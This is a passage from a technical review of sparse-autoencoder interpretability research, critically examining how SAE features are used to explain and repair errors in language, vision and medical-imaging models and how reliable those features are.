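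The researchers also adapted an older method, HalluSAE, which did no better. It selects features by their direct effect on the answer scores and trains a classifier on them to detect errors. Changing these features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, but did not correct significantly more answers than changing random features. The HalluSAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.775, while classifiers trained on random sets of active features reached 0.761. Information about coming errors is apparently so widespread that a feature can predict errors without having a special role in them.

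### Errors in written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. In the workshop paper *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) used SAE activations to investigate how individual units contribute to logical inconsistencies, factual hallucinations and arithmetic mistakes in these steps. They describe the work as an initial step.

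A feature that is active during arithmetic mistakes may respond to all arithmetic, so researchers also need to measure it during correct calculations. To test whether the feature contributes to the mistakes, they could copy SAE features from a correct attempt at a problem into a faulty one, much as *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* does with whole activations. This would adapt the method of *How does chain of thought think?*, which copies SAE features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. In that paper, copying the features made the answers more probable in the language model Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

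Problem difficulty can also make a classifier seem better at detecting errors than it is. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, without an SAE, to predict from a model's activations whether its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On new problems, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95. They then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which keeps difficulty constant. The wrong attempts still scored higher, by 0.55 standard deviations, but this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. Much of the classifier's success may therefore come from recognising hard problems.

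When Yuan and colleagues removed the direction that predicted errors from the two models they steered, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. They also patched in activations from correct solutions, but this is weaker evidence because some of the patches left the model unable to write coherent text, which would hide any benefit.

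A direction that correlates with errors may help the model correct them. *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1* describes a direction in a reasoning model that affects self-corrections, most of which begin with a word like "Wait". Suppressing the direction after the model had made a mistake stopped the model from correcting itself. Ranking directions by their correlation with errors could easily place such a direction near the top, and ablating it to improve the model would make the model worse.

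### Uses of a correlation with errors

Correlation can still narrow thousands of features to a few candidates. Gradients can then estimate each candidate's effect on the margin with one backward pass per input, and ablation can test the most promising ones. The candidates should also be checked on new data, where the correlation may be weaker.

Features can also help find mistakes in the labels, even if they didn't cause the model's errors. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students to explore the news classifier with SAEfarer for half an hour. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Reading the full articles would often settle this, although a report on a software company's profits could reasonably belong to either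 Business or Sci/Tech.

Features can also help group similar errors. In the invented example, the "Inc." feature is active in only a fifth of the Sci/Tech articles but in 46 of the 76 that the model labels Business. Reading those 46 would show that nearly all are about companies. Adding more such articles to the training data, or writing a clearer rule for labelling them, might reduce the errors, even though ablating the feature would not.

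## Changing the suspected features in aircraft and medical models

People draw three conclusions from experiments that change a suspected feature: that the feature marks a part of the image the classification depends on, that changing the feature repairs an error, or that the feature caused the error. To show that a feature marks a relevant region, it is enough to damage that region and compare the effect with damage elsewhere. To show repair, researchers need to change the feature on misclassified inputs, by an amount chosen without knowing the right answer. To show cause, they also need to know what the feature's activation would have been without the error, for example by measuring it on a matching clean input.

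Four of the five studies below use an SAE. Only the aircraft study blurs its images, and it starts from images that the network mostly classifies correctly.

### Blurring a region and suppressing its feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. The network classified 92.2% of test images correctly. Its last stage divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and produces 768 activations for each location, from which the SAE computes 8,192 features.

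Sharma picked eight features that were easy to interpret, for parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma tested the 50 image locations where it was most active, for a total of 400 cases, and changed either the image or the feature. The table gives the average results. The margin is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class.

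| Change | Rise in margin | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the marked location | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random location | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 locations around the marked one | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 random locations | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at the marked location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.001 | 0% |

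Blurring the larger marked region changed 88 of the 400 predictions, compared with 18 for random regions. Setting the feature to zero changed none of the predictions.

Both results can hold because the blur removes much more than one feature. It covers up to nine of the 49 locations and alters every feature that responds to detail there. Suppose a correct prediction has a margin of −4, and 40 features in the region each contribute −0.12. Blurring the region removes all 40 contributions, raising the margin to +0.8 and changing the label. Setting one feature to zero raises the margin only to −3.88. These numbers are invented, but the 40-fold difference is close to the measured average, with the blur having about 43 times the effect of suppressing the feature everywhere.

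After the last stage, the network averages the 49 locations before it classifies the image, so one location has little influence. Suppressing a feature everywhere lowered the true class's score about 15 times as much as suppressing it only at its strongest location, so the features were active well beyond the location Sharma used to interpret them.

Sharma concludes that the features help find relevant regions but that no single feature is decisive. The evidence that they help is good, though the random regions are a weak control because some of them probably show sky or plain fuselage. A better control would blur other detailed parts of the aircraft where the feature is inactive.

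A feature's specificity to one class was a poor predictor of how much its region affected the model's predictions. The 50 locations where one landing-gear feature was most active were all on Boeing 737s, but blurring the regions around them changed only 4% of predictions. A feature for the fairings under the wings was active on several aircraft families, and blurring its regions changed 54%.

The network may still use cabin windows and landing gear despite the zero in the last column, because the SAE may have several features for the same part, and removing one leaves the others. Sharma does not report how many features were active at each location, but the penalty on activity was weak, so hundreds may have been active. Each would then carry little evidence. Wong and colleagues repaired about 30% of errors by removing one neuron, but they chose the neuron that contributed most to each error,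 and their classifier had been refitted to use few neurons.

Since the blurred images have clean versions, comparing them also gives some evidence about how blur causes errors. Blurring the larger marked region lowered the true class's score by 4.503 on average and raised the strongest rival's by only about 0.4. That looks more like lost evidence for the true class than activation of the wrong class. However, the averages cover all 400 cases, most of which did not become errors, and Sharma measured only the selected feature, not the rival class's features.

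### Groups of features in mammograms

If many features share the evidence, removing several together should have a larger effect than removing one. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) tested groups of features in Mammo-CLIP, a version of CLIP for breast X-rays. The model classified images for the presence of a mass and, separately, a suspicious calcification. For each finding, Nakka averaged the activation of each of the SAE's 16,384 features over the images with the finding and over those without it, then ranked the features within each group.

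Keeping only the top ten or so features from each ranking and setting the rest to zero nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases. Setting more than about ten features to zero made AUROC drop sharply. In the aircraft network, by contrast, changing single features made almost no difference.

The two results are compatible because Nakka chose the most active features for a yes-or-no question, while Sharma chose eight varied features in a network with 70 classes. But Nakka reports no comparison with random groups of equally active features, so the drop may partly reflect how much activity the intervention removed.

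Some influential features were active in the wrong places. When Nakka compared feature activity with boxes radiologists had drawn around masses, three of the top ten features for the fine-tuned model matched none of the boxes. A group of features can therefore affect the prediction even if some of them respond to background. The experiment measured performance over all images and does not show which features produced the errors.

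### One dominant feature per class

In Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a single feature was enough to disable a class. Flovik trained SAEs on the 512 activations that enter the final layer of a ResNet-18. The network distinguishes ten classes of objects, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. For each class, Flovik selected the feature with the strongest average activation and reduced its influence by changing the final weights permanently:

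new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here α is the strength of the edit and cⱼ is the entry of the feature's direction for neuron j. With α = 2, a neuron with an entry of 0.5 loses all its influence, and one with an entry of 0.1 keeps 80%. The edit weakens the neurons that the feature uses, including their contributions to other features, so it differs from setting the feature to zero.

Suppressing the main church feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. As α increased, accuracy on churches stayed steady at first and then fell steeply. Flovik repeated the experiment with ten SAEs trained from different random starts. The SAEs learned different features, but their accuracy curves were almost identical, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

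These results don't show that the network computes with the particular features of any of these SAEs. Flovik also adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to change the final layer using a single photograph of the class and no SAE. This edit and adding a vector along the SAE feature's direction during use both disabled the class about equally well. Many different edits can lower a church's score enough that another class scores higher.

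The number and similarity of the classes probably explain part of the contrast with the aircraft network. When Flovik moved to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, features overlapped more between classes. One feature was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still lowered accuracy on that class, but strong edits did more damage to the other classes.

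When Flovik fine-tuned the ten-class network in batches of 8 to 16 images, moderate suppression could disable every class. With batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could be disabled completely. Whether one feature is decisive therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the SAE.

These results all demonstrate control over correct predictions, but control is weaker evidence about what caused a prediction. For example, one photograph in the paper contains a church and a golf ball, and the network labels it "church". Suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changes the label to "golf ball". If "golf ball" were the right answer, either edit would correct the error. Yet suppressing the church feature would suggest that the cause was wrong-class activation, while strengthening the golf-ball feature would suggest lost evidence, even though the photograph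 and its original activations are the same in both cases.

Changing another feature, for tower-like shapes, came closer to repairing errors. Flovik found that strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, and suppressing it lowered that accuracy. Suppressing it hardly affected accuracy on churches, presumably because other features, such as stained glass, also identify them. The model may have detected too little evidence of a tower shape in the misclassified pumps, or the extra activity may have outweighed another problem.

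### Rescaling features in tumour segmentations

Segmentation models label each pixel instead of the whole image. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) studies models that mark the parts of a brain tumour in MRI scans. It measures their accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50%.

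The researchers took the 60 cases with the worst segmentations from each of three patient groups. They multiplied the activations of the most active SAE features by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, then ran the rest of the network. Larger factors improved the segmentations most.

| | Adults | Children | Sub-Saharan African patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported as recovered | 70.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Mean Dice before | 25.3% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
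| Mean Dice after | 43.0% | 62.0% | 63.8% |

The figures of 60.0% and 63.3% correspond to 36 and 38 cases out of 60, but no whole number of cases out of 60 gives the adult figure of 70.6%. That figure either has a different denominator, such as 51 (36 cases) or 68 (48 cases), or contains a mistake.

The paper also does not define recovery. Among the children, the mean Dice score rose by only 3.2 points. If only the 36 recovered cases changed, they improved by about 5 points on average. Recovery therefore probably means some improvement rather than a correct segmentation.

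The 60 worst cases may also come from far fewer than 60 patients. A later test in the paper has 2,844 adult failures, but the adult dataset contains only 1,251 scans, so the cases in that test must be two-dimensional slices, several of which can come from the same patient. The 60 worst cases may be slices too.

The choice of scale is a larger problem. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they varied it only for analysis, and that the true Dice score would not be available in a hospital. They suggest choosing the scale from other signals, such as the model's uncertainty, but they report no test of this. The recovery rates are therefore best read as upper bounds.

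The paper does not make clear whether the researchers used one scaling factor for a whole group or the best one for each case, and this affects how much the results overstate the benefit. Choosing the best factor for each case could produce recoveries by luck. Suppose each of the four factors other than 1 had an independent 26% chance of slightly improving a segmentation. In about 70% of cases, at least one of them would then improve it. The best choice could also never lower the score, because a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

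Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with two ways of cleaning up the finished segmentation, neither of which helped much. They do not report how many failures recovered when they rescaled random features instead. In a separate test on whole datasets, steering random features had little effect on the average score, which is some reassurance that the recoveries depended on which features were rescaled.

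The features that improved the segmentations mostly encoded background, not tumour. Strengthening them reduced false tumour predictions. Most of them probably encoded background because the researchers selected the most active features, and most of an MRI scan is not tumour.

This finding makes it harder to infer what caused the errors. Strengthening the background evidence can correct a misclassified pixel of healthy tissue whether a tumour feature was too active or the background evidence had weakened, so the correction does not show which of the two happened. The fixed shift that reduced Whisper's false transcripts had the same limitation.

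Ahmed and colleagues also changed features linked to edema, the swelling around a tumour. They report recovering 1,344 (47%) of the 2,844 adult cases with a Dice score below 50% for edema. Suppressing the features helped mainly where the model had marked edema that was not there, and strengthening them helped where it had missed edema. The features evidently control how much edema the model marks, but these corrections do not show that the features were too active in the first group and too weak in the second. Comparing their activity in failed and successful segmentations with similar amounts of edema would test this.

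(The paper gives the mean edema score for these failures as 65.8% before the intervention. That is impossible if every case was below 50%, so the average must cover a wider set.)

Editing the features helped most when the adult model was applied to children. Lowering the edema features by a fixed amount raised the edema score from 39.4% to 74.2%. The unedited model had marked far too much edema, and the edit raised the share of its edema pixels that were correct from 22.2% to 73.7%. When the model trained on children was applied to adults, it missed edema, and the best edit raised the score only from 45.2% to 49.3%. Ahmed and colleagues tried edit strengths from −100 to 100 in this experiment, so these gains too may be larger than a user could obtain without the true labels.

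### One axis in blood cells and skin lesions

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) builds the decomposition into the classifier itself instead of using an SAE to explain the classifier. The classifier reads the activations of DINOv3, an image model whose weights stay fixed, and learns 12 concepts for each of 12 layers. Each concept has a presence between 0 and 1 and adds that presence times a fixed weight to each class's score. The method then groups the 144 concepts into four to six axes, each running between two opposites, such as immature and mature cells.

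The axes and a constant add up exactly to each class's score, so the margin splits into one part per axis with no reconstruction error. For comparison, Huang and colleagues compressed the same concepts with small SAEs, two of which left 41% and 50% of the margin unexplained. But these SAEs had only six features, far fewer than ordinary ones, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

Huang and colleagues examined 96 errors in which models confused two neighbouring classes of white blood cell, immature granulocytes and neutrophils. On average, the axis for cell maturity accounted for 58% of the margin in these errors, and the next axis accounted for 30%. Most of the errors involved cells close to the boundary between the classes, where specialists also disagree. The 96 errors come from three trained models and include both validation and test images, so the same cell may appear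 more than once.

The 58% shows where the model made the wrong choice, but the maturity axis should also carry much of the margin in correct classifications, because maturity distinguishes these classes. Each of the four axes also combines 36 concepts on average, which makes such a large share less surprising. Finding out whether something went wrong on the maturity axis would require comparing the errors with correctly classified cells of the same maturity.

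Huang and colleagues then tested how many errors they could correct by changing one axis. For each image, they found the axis that counted most against the true class and replaced its evidence with the average for that class. On skin lesions, this raised the average per-class accuracy from 82.3% to 94.8%. On the main blood-cell dataset, it rose only from 99.2% to 99.7% because few errors were left to correct.

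This procedure uses the true label twice, to choose the axis and to choose the replacement. Huang and colleagues therefore call the result an oracle upper bound. Inserting typical melanoma evidence into a misclassified melanoma would often help even if the original error had another cause. Replacing a random axis in the same way would show how much of the gain comes simply from inserting evidence for the correct class.

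The same test on single concepts gave a result similar to the aircraft one. Correcting the worst concept raised accuracy on skin lesions only to 85.1%, and it took 12 concepts to match the effect of one axis. An axis in the skin lesion model combines 24 concepts on average, so its effect is larger partly because changing it changes more of the model at once.

### An error with a known cause

Huang and colleagues provide much stronger causal evidence in an experiment where they introduced the cause of the errors themselves. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other skin lesions. The model learned to treat the dot as a sign of melanoma. When they reversed the pattern in the test images, putting the dot on the other classes, accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the original pattern. The reversal barely affected a model trained without dots.

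To trace the dot's effect, they showed the model each image with and without the dot, changing nothing else. One end of a single axis accounted for 83% of the resulting rise in melanoma evidence. They chose this axis on validation images, then removed it by replacing its evidence with the training average. This raised accuracy on the reversed test images from 58.1% to 78.0%. Removing the best other axis lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average.

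In this case, the researchers knew the cause of the errors, measured where it affected the decision, and showed that removing that part repaired many of the errors while removing other parts did not. The repair was incomplete, perhaps because some of the dot's effect passed through other axes. With a smaller dot on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, reversing the pattern lowered performance by 11.5 points, and removing the axis recovered only 5.2.

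The reversed images can cause two kinds of error. A dot on a harmless mole gives the model false evidence for melanoma, which is wrong-class activation. When a melanoma has no dot, the model lacks evidence it learned to use. A single accuracy figure does not show how many errors of each kind the removal corrected.

The experiment also shows how testing features one at a time could miss a real cause. Before Huang and colleagues grouped the concepts, the dot's effect was spread over all 12 layers. The strongest concept carried less than 10% of it, and 12 concepts together carried 80%. Suppressing only the strongest would have left most of the false evidence in place, even though the dot had caused the errors. The features that Sharma suppressed one at a time could have been parts of similar groups.

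## Whether the features themselves can be trusted

Most of the SAE experiments so far treat the list of features as a correct account of what a network's activations contain. If the list is wrong for a corrupted image, comparing it with the list for the clean image may not reveal the mistake, because both lists come from the same SAE. Several recent studies have tested how reliable SAE features are, but nearly all used language models and ordinary text, so their implications for noisy or blurred images are partly inferred.

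### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

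When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 features (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

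An SAE can score well while missing most features because the common ones account for most of the activity. In the second test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of it. This is a problem for corrupted inputs. A classifier may have features for graininess or smeared edges, but clean photographs seldom activate them, so an SAE trained on clean photographs would probably miss them. It would then have to represent a grainy photograph of a cat using other features, possibly one for a dog's rough coat.

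### Partly random SAEs

On the activations of real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that keep one part random:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random, and training determines only when each feature is active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
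- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training sets only its threshold and direction.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The classification task is to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from the single best feature. Guessing would score 50%. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

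| | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. In a deeper layer of Gemma, the trained SAE and the baselines all had editing scores of about 0.5, but this is weak evidence that they match, because an edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5.

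The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The comparison still weakens one common argument for SAE features, that people can understand them. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

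A smaller comparison on CLIP used the images that activate features in trained SAEs and in SAEs with random weights. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

A researcher who attributes an error to a wrong-class feature could repeat the analysis with a decoder frozen at random values. If the random directions explain and repair as many errors as the trained ones, the trained dictionary has added little.

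### Features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of each with random weights. As a control, they gave the normal models a new random vector for every token, which removed all information about the text.

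A language model again described each feature, then predicted whether marked tokens in a set of texts would activate it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Each text contains only a few of the many concepts in a language, and even a random network may preserve that pattern. But most features in random networks responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

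Because photographs also have structure, an SAE trained on an untrained image classifier might well have a feature for stripes or grain, and adding noise to the image would change that feature's activation. Training an SAE on a randomised copy of the classifier would help separate such effects from anything the network learned. If the same kind of feature activates more strongly on noisy cat photographs in both the trained and randomised classifiers, it probably reflects the image and may have nothing to do with the label.

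### The wrong number of active features

The average number of features that an SAE activates on an input is called its L0. Researchers often treat it as a free choice between fewer active features and a more accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a wrong L0 can make the SAE learn wrong features.

Their simplest example has five features at right angles, each active 40% of the time, so that two are active on average. The first tends to be active together with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learns all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, training mixes some of the first feature into the other four, even when the SAE starts with the correct directions. If the first feature instead tends to be inactive when the others are active, the part mixed into them is negative.

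In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every feature, while an L0 of 18 left many intact. The damage at an L0 of 5 improved the reconstruction, giving the trained SAE a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

This kind of mixing can make a loss of evidence for the correct class look like activation of a wrong-class feature. Cats and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so an SAE with too low an L0 might learn a dog feature that measures the dog evidence minus 0.3 times the cat evidence. If a clean photograph of a cat has cat evidence of 1 and dog evidence of 0.4, the dog feature is 0.1. If blur then cuts the cat evidence to 0.2 and leaves the dog evidence unchanged, the dog feature more than triples, to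 0.34.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 in real models by measuring the average overlap between feature directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that used only a few features also worked best near that level. Many public SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because in some layers it hardly changes over a wide range of L0 values.

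The SAE in Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier activates only 8 features per token. That may be too few, although the right number for BERT could be much lower than for these larger models. Corruption may also change the right number. Gorton and Lewis found nearly three times as many active features under a strong attack as on clean images, and a TopK SAE can't activate more than its fixed number.

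### Small changes that replace features

Even an SAE with a suitable L0 can exaggerate a small change in its input. Work on sparse coding, an older method that represents each input as a combination of a few dictionary patterns, shows how. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, Seung and a co-author (2022) applied sparse coding to the pixels of MNIST handwritten digits. They made tiny changes to each image and divided the size of the change in the code by the size of the change in the image.

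The codes were most sensitive to slight warping of the digit, which does not change its class. They were less sensitive to a shift towards another image, usually of a different digit, and least sensitive to Gaussian noise. By contrast, the hidden layer of a network trained to recognise digits was less sensitive to warping than to such a shift, as a classifier should be.

The sensitivity comes from overlapping patterns. If two active patterns have length 1 and an inner product of c, a change in the direction of their difference affects the code more than the image by a factor of

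1 / √(1 − c)

For two patterns with an inner product of c = 0.9, the factor is about 3.2. Moving all the activity from one to the other changes the input by a length of 0.45 but the code by 1.41. Larger groups of patterns can have a stronger effect. For one digit, no two active patterns had an inner product much above 0.6, which gives a factor of 1.6, but a combination of many patterns gave 6.3.

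In an SAE, a similar effect could replace a feature for cat fur on the list with one for dog fur, even though the network's activations had barely changed. This change would look like both lost evidence and wrong-class activation. Comparing the features' contributions to the margin would be less misleading than comparing their activations, because two features with nearly the same direction also have similar effects on the score.

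The low sensitivity to Gaussian noise is only partly reassuring. Random pixel changes mostly fall outside the few patterns active in a digit, but a deep classifier can turn that noise into a systematic change in its activations. Blur may be more like warping, since it alters the edges that many features represent. An SAE also computes its features in a single pass, whereas Seung and a co-author solved an optimisation problem for each image, so their numbers do not apply directly to SAEs.

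### Features that fail on shifted data

A feature may also stop responding when the input changes, even though the network still recognises the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, using either Gemma-2-9B's raw activations or SAE features computed from them. For eight of their 113 datasets, they then tested the classifiers on altered texts, such as translations, and those using raw activations usually performed better.

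One possible reason was that the SAE classifiers relied on irrelevant features. Removing those that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC on two tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052. The larger problem was that relevant features failed to generalize. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't activate on the French phrase.

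The feature may correctly describe something that the model represents separately for English. If it does not activate on translated text, that does not show that the model no longer recognises a living room. Similarly, a whisker feature that stops responding to a blurred cat may have represented only sharp whiskers, and the evidence of whiskers could still be in another feature or in the reconstruction error. Translation is a much bigger change than mild blur, though, and Olson and colleagues found that SAE features sometimes helped image classifiers on altered versions of ImageNet.

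### What the reconstruction error can hide

The reconstruction error e can contain features that are too rare for the dictionary to include, too weak to pass the sparsity rule, or specific to the corruption. Even if the features explain 95% of the variance, the length of e is typically about 22% of the activation vector's distance from the mean activation.

The error term can also mask a spurious SAE feature. The next table uses the same corruption as the earlier example of lost evidence, but the SAE now wrongly reports the dog feature's contribution as +4 instead of +1. Because the sum must still equal the true margin, e cancels the excess.

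| | Clean | Corrupted | Dog feature restored | Dog feature and e restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat feature | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog feature | +1 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Margin | −3 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

Even patching from the clean pair misleadingly suggests wrong-class activation. Restoring the dog feature corrects the label, but it does so by subtracting dog evidence that the corruption never added. Restoring e as well reveals the mistake, because the network then still outputs "dog". Like the sharp falls mentioned earlier, a rise in a feature's contribution is therefore suspect if e's contribution changes by the opposite amount.

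### Four checks for corrupted inputs

These problems suggest some checks before anyone blames an error on a feature:

1. Measure the reconstruction error on corrupted inputs at each severity, including its contribution to the margin. It also helps to run the network on the reconstruction alone, as Stevinson and colleagues did with attacked images. If the error disappears, its cause may be in e.
2. Train several SAEs from different random starts. Flovik's SAEs learned different features with almost the same effect on accuracy, and many of the features in *AudioSAE* did not recur. The combined contribution of all dog features may therefore be more stable than that of any one feature.
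3. Train another SAE on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. If the dog features no longer rise on corrupted cats, the original rise probably came from the first SAE.
4. Compare the result with raw activations. A linear classifier trained to separate clean cats from clean dogs can show whether corrupted cats move towards the dogs. At the last layer, the network's own cat and dog scores show which of the two changed.

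Passing one check is not enough to show that a feature can be trusted. Several SAEs with the same unsuitable L0 could all mix cats and dogs in the same way, because the mixing improves their reconstruction. A linear classifier doesn't share the SAE's sparsity constraint, but it can also fail on corrupted inputs.

### The case for SAEs

Some criticisms of SAEs concern their usefulness and provide little evidence about whether their features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues added classifiers based on SAE features to a set of standard ones and used validation data to choose the best for each of 113 tasks. On average, adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered performance. But a standard classifier can use any direction in the activations, so a classifier based on even a perfect list of features might not perform much better. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not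 regard their results as a wholesale critique of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise direct their criticism at the usual evaluations.

SAEs can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. It often responded to ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled acceptable. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than a standard classifier trained on the labels did. Some of the feature's apparent errors were therefore probably labelling errors.

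In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, another feature separated the two groups fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier that learned this pattern would misclassify human texts that end in a full stop.

Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed both faults through the SAE but later found them using standard classifiers too, so the SAE was not strictly necessary. An SAE is still useful at the start of an investigation because it offers thousands of features to look through, whereas a standard classifier gives one direction for a question someone has already asked.

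### A logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have become better at observing networks than at deciding what the observations establish. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They then propose five more, which raise these questions about a dog feature that becomes active on a blurred cat:

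- Is a single feature the right thing to study, or does a group of features or an attention head explain the error better?
- Does the network use the information in the feature, or is it merely present?
- If changing the feature changes the label, what does the feature normally do?
- How does it depend on other parts, for example on a cat feature that would normally suppress it?
- What stays the same when the random start, the network or the conditions change?

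Intervening on one part of a system does not prove what that part does. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption therefore came partly from disturbing other regions. Ablating a feature could similarly disturb later layers.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment on whether its principles lead to better explanations. But its last question has a practical use for SAEs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary between training runs, while the subspaces that groups of features occupy are reproducible. Finding that blur moves cat images towards the dog subspace in every training run would therefore be safer evidence than finding that one dog feature activates in one SAE.
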